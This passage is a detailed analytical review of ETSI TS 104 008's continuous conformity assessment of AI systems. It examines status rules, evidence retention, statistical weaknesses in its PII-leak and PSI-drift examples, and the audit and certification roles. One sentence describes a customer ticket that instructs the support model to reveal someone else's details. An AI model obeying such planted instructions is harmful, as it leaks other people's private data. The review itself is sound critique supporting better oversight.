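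Follow-up is also narrower under CABCA, which checks only the effect on the metric, whereas ISO asks for verification that the organisation completed the corrective action and that it worked. If the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.86 after the engineers retrain the model, the status improves, but with only 1,000 applicants a month, chance alone could produce that rise. Someone still has to find out what caused the failure and whether the retraining removed it.

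Several of the clause numbers ETSI gives do not match the 2018 ISO text, which makes the comparison harder to check. For example, ETSI cites clause 6.5 for audit findings and clause 6.6 for the report, but ISO covers findings in clause 6.4.8 and the report in clause 6.5.

TS 104 008 cites dated editions of two ISO standards, one on auditing and one on quality management, and newer editions of both have appeared since January 2026. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition in May. It mainly expands the guidance on remote auditing and keeps the clause numbers for the steps of an audit. A new edition of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management systems, followed on 16 September. It is the standard's first full revision in a decade, according to ANSI's *First Full Revision of ISO 9001 in a Decade Now Available* (2026). TS 104 008 still refers to the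 2018 auditing guidelines and the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, because under ETSI's rule for dated references only the cited version applies.

This mismatch has little practical effect on the cycle, because ETSI uses ISO 19011 only for the comparison and mentions ISO 9001 only when it introduces its basic assumptions. The mismatch will become more awkward as companies update their quality systems. Global ACI, an international organisation for accreditation bodies, has already published a timeline for moving certification to the 2026 edition of ISO 9001.

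### What "continuous" means

A "continuous" assessment under TS 104 008 recurs at intervals and need not be constant. The provider sets a frequency for each requirement, so it might check security logs every hour, the shortlisting ratio every month and robustness every quarter. This is much less demanding than the "automated, real-time conformity checks" that ETSI promises in its introduction, or its definition of continuous auditing as typically happening in real time or close to it.

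"Continuous" has a similar meaning in cloud security. *EMERALD* (2025), a paper on certifying cloud services, traces the idea to work by the EU's cybersecurity agency on a certification scheme. In that scheme, continuous monitoring means automatic monitoring, with data gathered "at discrete intervals with sufficient frequency". The process also includes notifying the outside assessment body of a major failure. ETSI requires the provider to make its reports available to such a body but does not separately require the provider to alert it.

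ETSI requires the provider to justify a threshold by the system's intended use, but the provider only has to state an assessment frequency, not show that it is sufficient. A company could write "yearly" beside every requirement and still satisfy the wording, provided it also assessed each new model. Traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS, Knoblauch's institute, so for a system whose model seldom changes, CABCA could be as infrequent as the audits it is meant to improve on. Requiring providers to justify each frequency by how quickly a fault could harm people would close this gap with little extra work.

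### Approving the method and reviewing the results

Under ETSI's specification, stakeholders approve the method once, before the assessments begin, and then review the Assessment Reports frequently. If they have agreed in advance that 0.80 is the right threshold, they do not need to argue about it every month. The early approval also makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient threshold after seeing the result.

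The stakeholders approve the method again only after "significant changes" to the AI system, its data or the Conformity Specification. ETSI does not define "significant" here either. The March retraining starts a new assessment, but whether it also requires a new approval is a matter of judgement.

The list of changes also omits the Operationalization Specification. If the software fails with 0.77 and the company lowers the threshold to 0.75, the system, its data and the legal requirements stay the same, so on a literal reading nobody has to approve the method again. An outside auditor may have to accept the new threshold, but a company that assesses itself could make the change alone. ETSI surely did not intend this, since the separation exists to build trust in the method. ETSI could prevent it by requiring fresh approval for any change to a metric, threshold or measurement.

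ETSI also does not say which stakeholders must approve, or what happens if one refuses. It defines a stakeholder as anyone with an interest or concern in the system, including people the system affects. For the hiring software, that includes the employers who buy it and every applicant.

### How the status changes

Under clause 9.4.1, the system receives a conformity status when its results match the predefined values. If the results deviate, the status "shall be either revoked or adjusted". Clause 10.2.4 lists three levels: compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. ETSI does not connect the two clauses or define "adjusted" or "partially compliant", but "adjusted" presumably means changed to partially compliant.

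ETSI's examples use different terms again, "conformant" and "non-conformant (temporary)". A person can guess that "conformant" means the same as "compliant", but a program may treat them as different statuses. If the hiring company's software accepts a supplier's model only when the reported status is "conformant", it could reject a supplier that reports "compliant".

A harder problem is how to combine many results into one status. Suppose the hiring software has 20 metrics and fails one. Clause 9.4.1 seems to rule out full compliance, but ETSI gives no rule for choosing between the two lower levels. The company could adopt any of these:

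- **By number:** the software is partially compliant because it passes 19 of 20 metrics.
- **By importance:** the software is non-compliant if the failed metric belongs to a critical requirement, and partially compliant otherwise.
- **By any failure:** the software is non-compliant whenever it fails a metric.

Counting passes gives discrimination against women the same weight as a slow response time. The strictest rule would change the status too often, because measurements vary by chance. If a sound system has a 2% chance of failing each of 20 independent metrics, it will fail at least one in about 33% of cycles. A status that changes this often for no good reason would soon lose its value as a warning. Deciding by importance seems best. ETSI already asks the organisation to mark how critical each requirement is, but does not use that mark to determine the status.

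Measurements also run at different frequencies, so on 20 April the company may have an hourly security result from that morning, a shortlisting ratio from 1 April and a robustness test from February. ETSI calls a cycle a complete update of the status, but does not say whether a cycle that measures only security should carry the older results forward. If it should, a system can be "compliant" on 20 April based on a test from February; otherwise, the status covers only part of the Conformity Specification. Showing the date of each result beside the overall status would at least let readers see how old the evidence is.

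Sometimes an assessment produces no result, perhaps because a log file is missing or the script crashes. None of the three levels fits this case. Reporting the requirement as "not assessed" would be more honest than keeping the last status, which would let a broken measurement hide a failure.

ETSI requires the status to be revoked or adjusted but sets no deadline. The company could change the status as soon as a result crosses the threshold, wait for a second failure, or have someone investigate first. One of ETSI's examples mentions three consecutive days above a threshold, but the example's listed requirement and metric contain no three-day rule. Waiting can be reasonable for a metric that varies by chance, but not for a leak of applicants' personal data. ETSI also does not specify whether a single pass restores the status, and it does not require the company to suspend software that has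 lost it.

The provider makes these decisions because clause 10.2.3 calls for "triggers and escalation mechanisms" in the Operationalization Specification's documentation but does not prescribe any. Some freedom is necessary, since a medical device and a film recommender should not follow the same deadlines. But the provider has an interest in keeping a favourable status. ETSI could leave the details to the provider and still require a written rule for combining results, handling missing ones and changing the status, with stakeholders approving the rule before the first cycle. Without such a rule, two companies with identical measurements can report different statuses while both following the specification.

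### What the company keeps and who sees it

The company has to store every metric with its value, the outcome of each comparison with a threshold, and the finished reports. ETSI wants the records to be searchable, encrypted, automatically archived and open only to authorised people. Each record must be traceable to its assessment cycle and to that cycle's operationalization documents. An auditor needs the version of the rules that applied at the time, because a stored ratio of 0.77 fails under a threshold of 0.80 but would pass if the threshold were later lowered to 0.75.

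Traceability has to work in both directions, so that the company can follow a failed result back to the law and can find every metric it needs to revise when a legal requirement changes. ETSI also calls for integrity checks, which help show that nobody has altered the records.

The company mostly decides how long to keep the records, although ETSI wants the company's policy to reflect the law and industry standards. ETSI's examples use 180 and 365 days. Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. ETSI intends CABCA's evidence to go into that documentation, so a provider that copies the periods from the examples could delete records it still needs.

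Clause 9.3 lists results, outcomes and reports for storage, but not the logs behind them. Clause 10.2.4 includes logs and data excerpts in the evidence but sets no retention period for them. If the company deletes the shortlisting logs after a year, an auditor can still read that the ratio was 0.75 but can no longer recalculate it. Keeping the logs longer means holding more personal data about rejected applicants. The company could reduce this conflict by replacing names with codes and deleting the parts of each CV that the calculation does not use.

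Clause 10.4 sets out what each audience receives:

| Audience | Documentation |
|---|---|
| Provider | Everything, including design decisions and version history |
| Conformity assessment body | Mapping of requirements, test protocols, results and audit logs |
| Regulator | Conformity status, deviations in risk and mapping to legal requirements |
| Operator of the system | Monitoring dashboards and alerts |
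| Users and people affected | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety |

The obligation to provide different profiles comes from TS 104 008 itself. ETSI writes that its earlier documentation guidelines "mandated" these profiles, but ETSI (2025) describes those guidelines as recommendations, and its list of verbal forms does not include "shall", the word that marks a requirement.

The division is broadly sensible, since an engineer needs to know which test failed and a regulator needs to know which legal requirement that test concerns. Job applicants get the least information, because the profile for affected people does not mention the conformity status and ETSI sets no minimum content for the public summaries. A company could publish a page saying that it regularly tests its software for fairness, without giving the ratio, the threshold or the months in which the software failed.

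## The specification's two examples and the statistics behind them

Annex A of TS 104 008 applies the method to two fictional companies. A customer-support assistant passes its check for leaked personal data, and a sales forecaster fails its check for drift. ETSI includes every item for both examples, from the legal source to the report, so readers can judge whether the numbers support the verdicts.

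### The support assistant

ACME Support Solutions develops an AI assistant that reads customers' tickets, summarizes them and drafts replies for human agents. The main risk is that a customer's name, email address or phone number ends up in a summary or system log, which could breach the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Conformity Specification | Prevent clear-text personal data in outputs and logs; sources: GDPR Article 25 (data protection by design), AI Act Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) |
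| Quality Dimensions | Privacy, accountability |
| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs; checked weekly and at each deployment |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data; at most 0.5% |
| Measurement | Automated scan of production logs and sampled outputs; results kept for 180 days |
| Assessment Report | 1 July to 1 August 2025: 0.3%, pass, "conformant" |

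The scanner uses a named-entity recognition model, a machine-learning model that tags names in text, to look for people. It uses fixed patterns, such as characters on both sides of an @ sign, to catch email addresses and phone numbers.

The requirement allows no personal data at all, but the metric allows it in one output out of 200. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and adds that ACME's engineers documented a leak rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. The first argument only justifies tolerating harmless hits, while the second accepts real leaks. A pass permits up to 5,000 hits per million outputs, and the reported rate of 0.3% amounts to 3,000. The status is "conformant" whether those 3,000 are all false alarms, which harm nobody's privacy, or all summaries and replies that contain real personal data.

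The metric also doesn't specify what to count. A draft reply that begins with the customer's name contains clear-text personal data, so a scanner that applied the metric literally would flag most replies that open with a polite greeting. ACME presumably exempts the greeting, but the file has no such rule.

Counting replies and log entries together can hide a serious problem. Suppose ACME scans 1,000 replies and finds personal data in 30, a rate of 3%. If it also scans 9,000 log entries and finds none, the combined rate is 0.3%, which passes. Separate metrics for replies and logs would prevent this.

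Averaging over time can also hide a failure, as it did with the hiring software's retrained model. ACME is supposed to scan every week, but the report gives one figure for the whole month. If four weekly scans of equal size had rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.9%, the average would be 0.3%, and the month would pass even though the latest week failed.

### How much a rate of 0.3% shows

The report gives no sample size, so nobody can tell how close 0.3% is to the true rate. If ACME found 3 hits in 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, an exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.87%, which is consistent with a true rate well below or well above the 0.5% limit. With 30 hits in 10,000 outputs, the interval would run from about 0.20% to 0.43%, entirely below the limit. To bring the upper end below 0.5%, ACME would need roughly 5,000 outputs at an observed rate of 0.3%, or about 740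 if it found no hits.

A small sample causes errors in both directions. Suppose ACME scans 1,000 outputs a week and passes the assistant if it finds no more than 5 hits. An assistant with a true rate of 0.6%, which should fail, passes about 45% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.4%, which should pass, fails about 21% of the time. With 10,000 outputs and a limit of 50 hits, those figures fall to about 11% and 5%.

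Weekly scans have an advantage over a single audit. The assistant with the 0.6% rate has only about a 4% chance of passing four weekly scans of 1,000 in a row. But ACME benefits only if it assesses the weeks together, for example by pooling the hits while the model stays the same. If it lets each pass restore the "conformant" status, the assistant will alternate between "conformant" and "non-conformant" without any change in its behaviour.

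All of these figures assume a random sample. ETSI's example specifies a folder of sampled outputs but not how ACME chooses them. A company that scans only the first thousand outputs each Monday could miss a fault triggered by long tickets that one customer sends on Fridays.

Pinterest's method for measuring harmful content is a good practical comparison. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest therefore samples risky-looking content more often, records each item's chance of selection, and uses those chances to weight the results so that they represent the whole platform. It publishes every estimate with a 95%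 interval and alerts someone when the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect. The system has run daily for over a year, so the omission in ETSI's example is not due to any technical obstacle.

### Correcting for the scanner's mistakes

A larger sample does not help if the scanner itself is wrong. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of outputs with a leak that the scanner flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of clean outputs that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true leak rate, the scanner reports on average

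q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the leaks it finds and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this formula to Rogan and Gladen's work of 1978 and apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. It works equally well for a scanner, provided that the scanner does better than chance. ACME's 0.3% could then mean any of the following:

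| Leaks the scanner finds (Se) | Clean outputs it flags (1 − Sp) | Corrected leak rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.30% | Pass |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.11% | Pass |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.40% | Pass |
| 50% | None | 0.60% | Fail |

If the scanner misses half the leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured leak rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which turns a pass into a fail. With no false alarms, the scanner has to find at least 60% of leaks for the true rate to be within the limit. If it instead flags 0.3% of clean outputs by mistake, the corrected rate is zero.

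Recent tests show that real scanners vary enough for this to matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three scanners, including Microsoft's Presidio, which combines patterns with a name-recognition model much as ACME's scanner does. They put invented personal data in 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Presidio found 89% of the personal data in the tidy texts and 78% in the messy ones. Support tickets are probably more like the messy texts.

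The type of data matters a lot. In the messy texts, Presidio found about 95% of names and email addresses and 76% of phone numbers, the three kinds that ETSI mentions. At those rates, ACME's assistant would still pass. But Presidio found only 46% of locations. If every leak were a location, ACME's 0.3% result would rise to about 0.66%, and the assistant would fail.

Sensitive information is even harder to detect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items but only 7% of the most sensitive, which include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Two general language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77% of the most sensitive items. With a sensitivity of 7%, a measured rate of 0.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 4%. The benchmark has 51 types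 of data, and part of Presidio's low score probably comes from types and languages that its rules do not cover. ACME's scanner has gaps of this kind too. For example, a customer who asks for a refund because of an operation has disclosed health information, which name models and email patterns are not designed to detect.

These percentages do not transfer directly to ACME's metric, because both papers count individual items of personal data, whereas ACME counts outputs that contain any. A scanner that misses an address but finds a name in the same output still flags that output, so its sensitivity per output is often higher than per item.

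False alarms can distort the result more than missed leaks because clean outputs are much more common. Dobi and colleagues calculate that, when the true rate is 0.1%, a scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items produces about as many false hits as real ones. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. For ACME, that threshold is 0.03%, or 3 false alarms per 10,000 clean outputs.

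But the correction needs its own data. To estimate a false-alarm rate, ACME must run the scanner on outputs that people have already read and found clean. Suppose it uses 1,000 of these and the scanner flags one, a rate of 0.1%. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, uncertainty about this rate then contributes about three times as much variance as a sample of 10,000 scanned outputs. A correction based on a small test can therefore be less precise than the number it corrects.

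Having a person read every hit would take less work. With 30 hits, this takes less than an hour and removes all the false alarms. Missed leaks are harder to find because someone would have to read thousands of outputs to discover a few. Instead, ACME could insert invented customers' details into test outputs and count how many the scanner catches. This would also help meet ETSI's rule that the account of uncertainty must cover any AI in the testing tool, which here includes the name-recognition model.

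### The demand forecaster

ACME Retail Analytics supplies a large online shop with a model that predicts the coming week's sales for thousands of products. The shop uses the forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. If customers' behaviour changes and the model does not adapt, the shop either pays for stock it cannot sell or runs out of products people want.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Conformity Specification | Continuously monitor drift that affects prediction quality; sources: AI Act Articles 9 and 15 |
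| Quality Dimensions | Robustness, accuracy |
| Requirement | "Significant population drift should be detected and addressed"; checked daily and at each deployment |
| Metric | Population Stability Index (PSI); at most 0.20 |
| Measurement | Compare the distribution of inputs in training with that in production; results kept for 365 days |
| Assessment Report | 1 to 7 August 2025: 0.27, fail, "non-conformant (temporary)" |

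The report also records a nonconformity, PSI above the threshold for three consecutive days. By 15 August, ACME plans to retrain the model on recent data and update the feature normalization, which rescales inputs before the model uses them.

The requirement is for ACME to detect drift and deal with it, but the metric, PSI, shows only that drift exists. A company that spots a PSI of 0.27 on the first day and repairs the model by the weekend has met the requirement but fails the metric. Better metrics would be the time from the start of drift to its detection and the time from detection to repair.

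### What PSI calculates

PSI compares how often an input takes values in different ranges, called bins, during training and in live use. If e is a bin's share of the training data and a is its share of the live data, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Each bin adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount otherwise, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Suppose one of the forecaster's inputs is a product's sales in the previous week, and ACME sets the bins so that each holds a quarter of the training data. In August, more products sell slowly.

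| Previous week's sales | Training share (e) | Live share (a) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| 5 to 19 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 20 to 99 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 100 or more | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.228** |

The result of about 0.23 exceeds ACME's limit of 0.20. The top bin contributes 60% of the total because PSI rises sharply when a bin shrinks to a small fraction of its former share.

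The index has no natural unit. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends an alternative, the overlap, for its simplicity. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin, which here is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%. A manager who has to approve a threshold can understand "80% of the data still falls in the same places" without understanding logarithms.

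PSI also depends on the choice of bins. If ACME merges the two lower bins and the two upper ones, the training shares become 50% and 50% and the live shares 70% and 30%. PSI then falls to about 0.17, and the same data pass. ETSI's example doesn't specify the number of bins or their boundaries, so two companies could apply the same metric to the same data and reach opposite verdicts. The example also reports only one PSI for a model that presumably has many inputs. That figure could be the highest, the average or the value for a single important input.

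As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the formula also gives infinity if a bin has data in one period and none in the other. Some versions leave out a bin with no live data, so a category that disappears adds nothing to the score. With 50 observations spread over ten equal bins, at least one bin is empty by chance about 5% of the time. ACME has to choose a rule for empty bins before it can automate the check.

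### False alarms and sample size

PSI and its usual thresholds come from banking, where lenders check whether current borrowers resemble those whose data was used to build a credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. ETSI cites the same bands as a common rule, but ACME's team chooses 0.20 as its trigger without giving a reason. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that practitioners use such benchmarks without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real shifts.

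If the live data have not drifted and the training sample is very large, the number of live observations multiplied by PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared random errors. Its degrees of freedom are the number of bins minus one. With 50 live observations in ten bins, a PSI of 0.20 corresponds to a chi-square value of 50 × 0.20 = 10 with 9 degrees of freedom, so a threshold of 0.20 would produce a false alarm about 35% of the time.

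The average explains why the rate is so high. Without any drift, PSI averages about (bins − 1) / observations, which here is 9 / 50 = 0.18. A completely stable system therefore scores just under the limit on a typical day. More data or fewer bins quickly solve the problem:

| Observations per day | Chance of exceeding 0.20 without drift, 5 bins | The same, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 35% |
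| 100 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 200 | Practically none | Practically none |

The formula is an approximation that somewhat understates the false alarm rate for small samples. In simulations with 50 observations and ten bins, Potgieter and colleagues found that PSI reached 0.25 without drift in 23.6% of samples, whereas the formula gives about 19%. So the true rate for a limit of 0.20 is probably a little above 35%.

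This makes the three consecutive days in ACME's failure report important. Suppose ACME collects 50 independent observations a day and nothing drifts. The forecaster fails at least once in about 95% of weeks if a single day above 0.20 counts as a failure, but in about 15% of weeks if failure takes three such days in a row. Because the three-day rule is missing from the requirement and the metric, software that reads ACME's file would apply the one-day rule.

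A forecaster for thousands of products probably produces far more than 50 observations a day. With 5,000 observations in ten bins, a stable input would have an average PSI of about 0.002, and a PSI of 0.27 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. ETSI's example therefore most likely shows a real change. The same threshold becomes risky when a company applies it to something with fewer observations, such as one product category, a new regional shop or a hospital ward.

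Large samples have the opposite weakness. Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a moderate real shift, with a true PSI of 0.10, in ten bins. The measured value reached 0.25 in about 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500, so a company with more data would be much less likely to act on the same shift. Because PSI settles close to its true value with a lot of data, a fixed limit of 0.25 will not detect a smaller shift, even an important one.

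One remedy is to derive the limit from the sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that draws many random samples of the right size from the training shares, calculates PSI for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of them exceed. With ten bins, the chi-square formula gives a limit of about 0.34 for 50 observations and about 0.017 for 1,000.

This removes most false alarms, but with enough data it flags changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. In a sample of 100,000, a standard test finds that change statistically significant, although few lenders would care. Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask the company to state first how large a shift in any bin it can tolerate. They then calculate limits that account for both that tolerance and the sample size. This suits CABCA well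 because a company can justify a tolerated shift of, say, five percentage points by the system's intended use, as ETSI requires for thresholds.

### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

Even a perfectly calibrated PSI would not show whether the forecasts are good, because a model can still predict well after its inputs change and can predict badly when they look the same as before.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) distinguishes the causes. In covariate drift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In concept drift, that relation changes. Data corruption is a fault in the supply of data, which alters the recorded inputs but not the relation that the model should learn. For ACME's forecaster, they might look like this:

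| Event | PSI of the inputs | Forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| The shop adds many slow-selling products, which the model forecasts well | Rises | Little change |
| A competitor cuts its prices, and the model has no data on competitors | Little change at first | Rise |
| A software update sends prices in cents instead of euros | Rises | Rise until someone repairs the data |

The first case is a false alarm caused by real but harmless drift, unlike the false alarms caused by small samples. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that methods based on input distributions may detect shifts that do not affect overall performance. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) makes the same point and treats detecting a decline in the model's performance as a separate problem.

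The second case is worse because PSI may not change while the shop loses money. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), it is mathematically impossible to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes from the inputs alone if their distribution stays the same. In the paper's simulation of such a change, none of its input-based measures moved. ETSI lists a competitor's campaign among the causes of drift that its example should catch, but PSI would catch it only indirectly, once lower sales had fed back into the model as inputs.

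A company needs outcome data to detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes checking first whether the mix of outcomes has changed and, if not, comparing inputs and outcomes together. Banks rely on PSI because their outcomes arrive late. A lender may wait twelve months to find out who has defaulted, so in the meantime it checks whether its applicants still resemble earlier ones.

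ETSI's ACME example names accuracy as a quality dimension but measures only the model's inputs, even though the shop could measure forecast error directly and use PSI as an early warning. The model predicts one week ahead, so a week later ACME can compare the forecast with actual sales. Stock shortages complicate the comparison because sales don't show further demand for a product that has sold out, but ACME can exclude those products or treat them separately.

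ACME plans to repair the model by retraining it on recent data, but nothing in the report shows that ACME has looked for the cause of the problem. If the cause is prices in the wrong currency unit, the model would learn from corrupted data, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* calls an error rather than a repair. The right response would be to fix the data and perhaps return to an earlier version of the model.

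Retraining also changes the baseline for PSI, which compares live data with training data. Once ACME trains on August's data, the two will look alike and PSI will drop. ETSI presents the example as a demonstration of the whole loop from detection to a repair plan, but PSI cannot confirm that the repair worked, because the next report will probably show a pass even if the new model forecasts worse than the old one.

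### The examples beside ETSI's own rules

Both cases also depart from the main text of the specification in several places:

| Rule | Support assistant | Demand forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Include unwanted bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as dimensions (clause 8.1.2.1) | None of the four | Accuracy and robustness only |
| Link results to requirements through risks (clause 10.3) | Describes the risk in the introduction; no item for it | The same |
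| Justify the threshold by use and setting, and refer to the risk class (clause 8.1.4.2) | States that engineers found 0.5% acceptable; no risk class | Cites an industry rule; no risk class |
| Identify known sources of uncertainty in the measurement (clause 8.1.5.2) | Mentions false positives; no figures | None |

Some of the named dimensions also lack a metric. The assistant's file includes accountability, but the file's only metric is the leak rate. The assistant, which summarizes tickets and drafts replies, is also renamed "TicketClassifier v1.4" in its report, although ETSI asks for unambiguous identification.

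The missing risk class matters because Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, which the examples cite as sources, apply to high-risk systems, and neither a ticket assistant nor a retail forecaster is obviously one. ACME may still adopt those articles voluntarily, but a customer who sees "EU AI Act Art.15" beside the word "conformant" could easily conclude that the law required the check and that the assistant met the whole article, including its provisions on cybersecurity.

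However, the annex is informative, which in ETSI's documents means that it contains no requirements, and it calls its cases illustrative. An example might follow a single requirement to keep the tables short. The departure from the minimum of four dimensions may even point to a fault in the rule. Requiring four for every system seems too rigid, because it is hard to see what unwanted bias would mean for a model that forecasts kettle sales. Cybersecurity is relevant to the assistant, though, because a customer could write a ticket that instructs the model to reveal someone else's details. Scanning ordinary outputs would be a poor test of whether such an attack works.

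The defence is weaker for the statistics. ETSI also calls the examples "end-to-end" and states that both chains follow clause 10.3, but the missing risk item contradicts this. The examples are the only complete worked cases in the document, so many companies will probably use them as templates. A company that copies the assistant's report will publish a rate without a sample size, which undermines the one requirement the example covers.

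A second version could correct this in a few lines. The assistant's report might list 30 hits in 10,000 randomly sampled outputs, all confirmed by a person, for a rate of 0.30% (95% interval: 0.20% to 0.43%). It might also include that the scanner found 95 of 100 planted leaks. The forecaster's file would need the bins, the number of observations per day, the three-day rule and a limit on forecast error.

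## Self-assessment, outside assessment and certification

Every assessment cycle produces a report, and someone has to judge it and declare whether the system conforms. Clause 6.2 of TS 104 008 lets the provider review the report itself and record the status (self-assessment), give it to an independent outside body (third-party assessment), or have an accredited certification body audit it and issue a certificate (certification).

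### Who does what

Clause 6.3 divides the work between the auditee, the auditing party and the "Entity for Attestation of Conformity", which issues the official statement.

| Task | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the scope | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Choose metrics and thresholds | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Run the measurements, generate the report | Provider | Provider | Provider |
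| Verify or accept the scope and metrics | Provider | Outside body, "where applicable" | Certification body, "where applicable" |
| Judge the report | Provider | Outside body | Certification body |
| Issue the statement | Provider | Usually the outside body | Certification body |

The company with the hiring software therefore decides which laws to include, sets the threshold of 0.80 and runs the script, whichever path it takes. An outside party can influence those choices mainly through its duty to "verify or formally accept" them "where applicable". ETSI gives third-party assessment as an example of where this applies, so the duty probably covers every outside assessment. But an auditor who accepts the thresholds without examining them has arguably met it. Knoblauch and Großmann's 2023 design was stricter, requiring an auditor to verify the scope and the set-up before the first cycle and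 again after any change.

The outside party then judges the system against the criteria in the provider's file, using evidence that the provider supplies. TS 104 008 gives the outside party no right to run its own tests, interview recruiters or request logs that the measurements do not use. The outside party would have to secure those rights by contract.

This limits the value of an outside assessment, especially an automated one. ETSI suggests that the provider offer its results through a secure interface, so that the outside body's software can read them and update the status automatically. If that software compares the provider's ratio of 0.82 with the provider's threshold of 0.80, it will produce the same result as the provider's own assessment. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a proposal for grading the independence of audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026)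 point out that a checking program inherits the faults of any data connection it shares with the system it checks. A program that uses the provider's data, metric and threshold is even less independent.

Certification can build on either self-assessment or outside assessment. The certification body may therefore start from a report that only the provider has reviewed, but it still has to make its own assessment.

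People who see only the status may not know whether it came from a self-assessment or an outside assessment. The sample reports in Annex A leave out who judged the result, and every "Assessor" in the two examples is an in-house team. A customer who reads "conformant" could easily assume that an outsider had confirmed the result. Adding a field that names the auditing party would prevent this.

### The living certificate

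ETSI describes a "living certificate", for which the certification body's software reads the provider's stream of evidence and can automatically trigger updates, renewals or revocations. An ordinary certificate, by contrast, stays valid until it expires or the certifier withdraws it.

The main benefit is speed. In the earlier example, the faulty model of 21 March first failed a measurement on 1 May. A living certificate could end that day. If the certifier visited only once a year, in January, the old certificate could remain valid for another eight months while the software put women at a disadvantage.

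Under ETSI's specification, the provider is liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity. The certification body is liable for running the automated assessment and the decision logic impartially and correctly, as the certification scheme's rules define them.

Under this division, the provider is responsible if an engineer at the hiring company edits the logs, and the certifier is responsible if its software misreads a ratio of 0.65 as 6.5 and renews the certificate. The case that may well matter most to a rejected applicant is one where the logs are genuine and the software works, but the metric does not detect the bias. Neither party is responsible for this failure under the division, because the evidence has integrity and the certifier has executed the logic correctly.

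A standards body also cannot decide who pays damages. Legislatures and courts do that, and the parties to a contract can divide liability between themselves. The provider and the certifier could copy ETSI's division into their contract, but it would not bind an applicant who never signed it. The sentence on liability is not a requirement of the specification, because it is worded "is liable" rather than "shall". ETSI also disclaims, in the opening pages, any warranty that the document conforms to any law. The division is best read as a suggestion for a contract, and it is reasonable because each party answers for what it controls. A contract would still need a clause on who answers for the choice of metric.

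### Protecting the evidence from the provider

A living certificate is only as reliable as the data behind it, which come from the provider that wants to keep the certificate. ETSI calls for encrypted storage, access for authorised staff only, integrity checks and a secure interface. Encryption and access control mainly keep outsiders away and do little to stop the provider from tampering with the data, because it holds the keys and decides who is authorised.

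Knoblauch and Großmann noted that the auditee can alter evidence on its own premises. Their design has four safeguards against this, but TS 104 008 prescribes none of them.

The auditor, not the provider, evaluates the results. The provider's system sends the input values for each metric, and either the raw data or a hash of the data (explained below), to an interface called the Audit API. For the hiring software, it would send the numbers of applicants and shortlisted candidates of each sex, and the auditor's system would calculate the ratio and compare it with the threshold of 0.80. The provider couldn't report 0.75 as 0.85 or quietly lower the threshold. Clause 9.1 of TS 104 008 still mentions sending values to "the auditing entity", but clause 6.3.2 puts the auditee in charge of the whole run, including the report.

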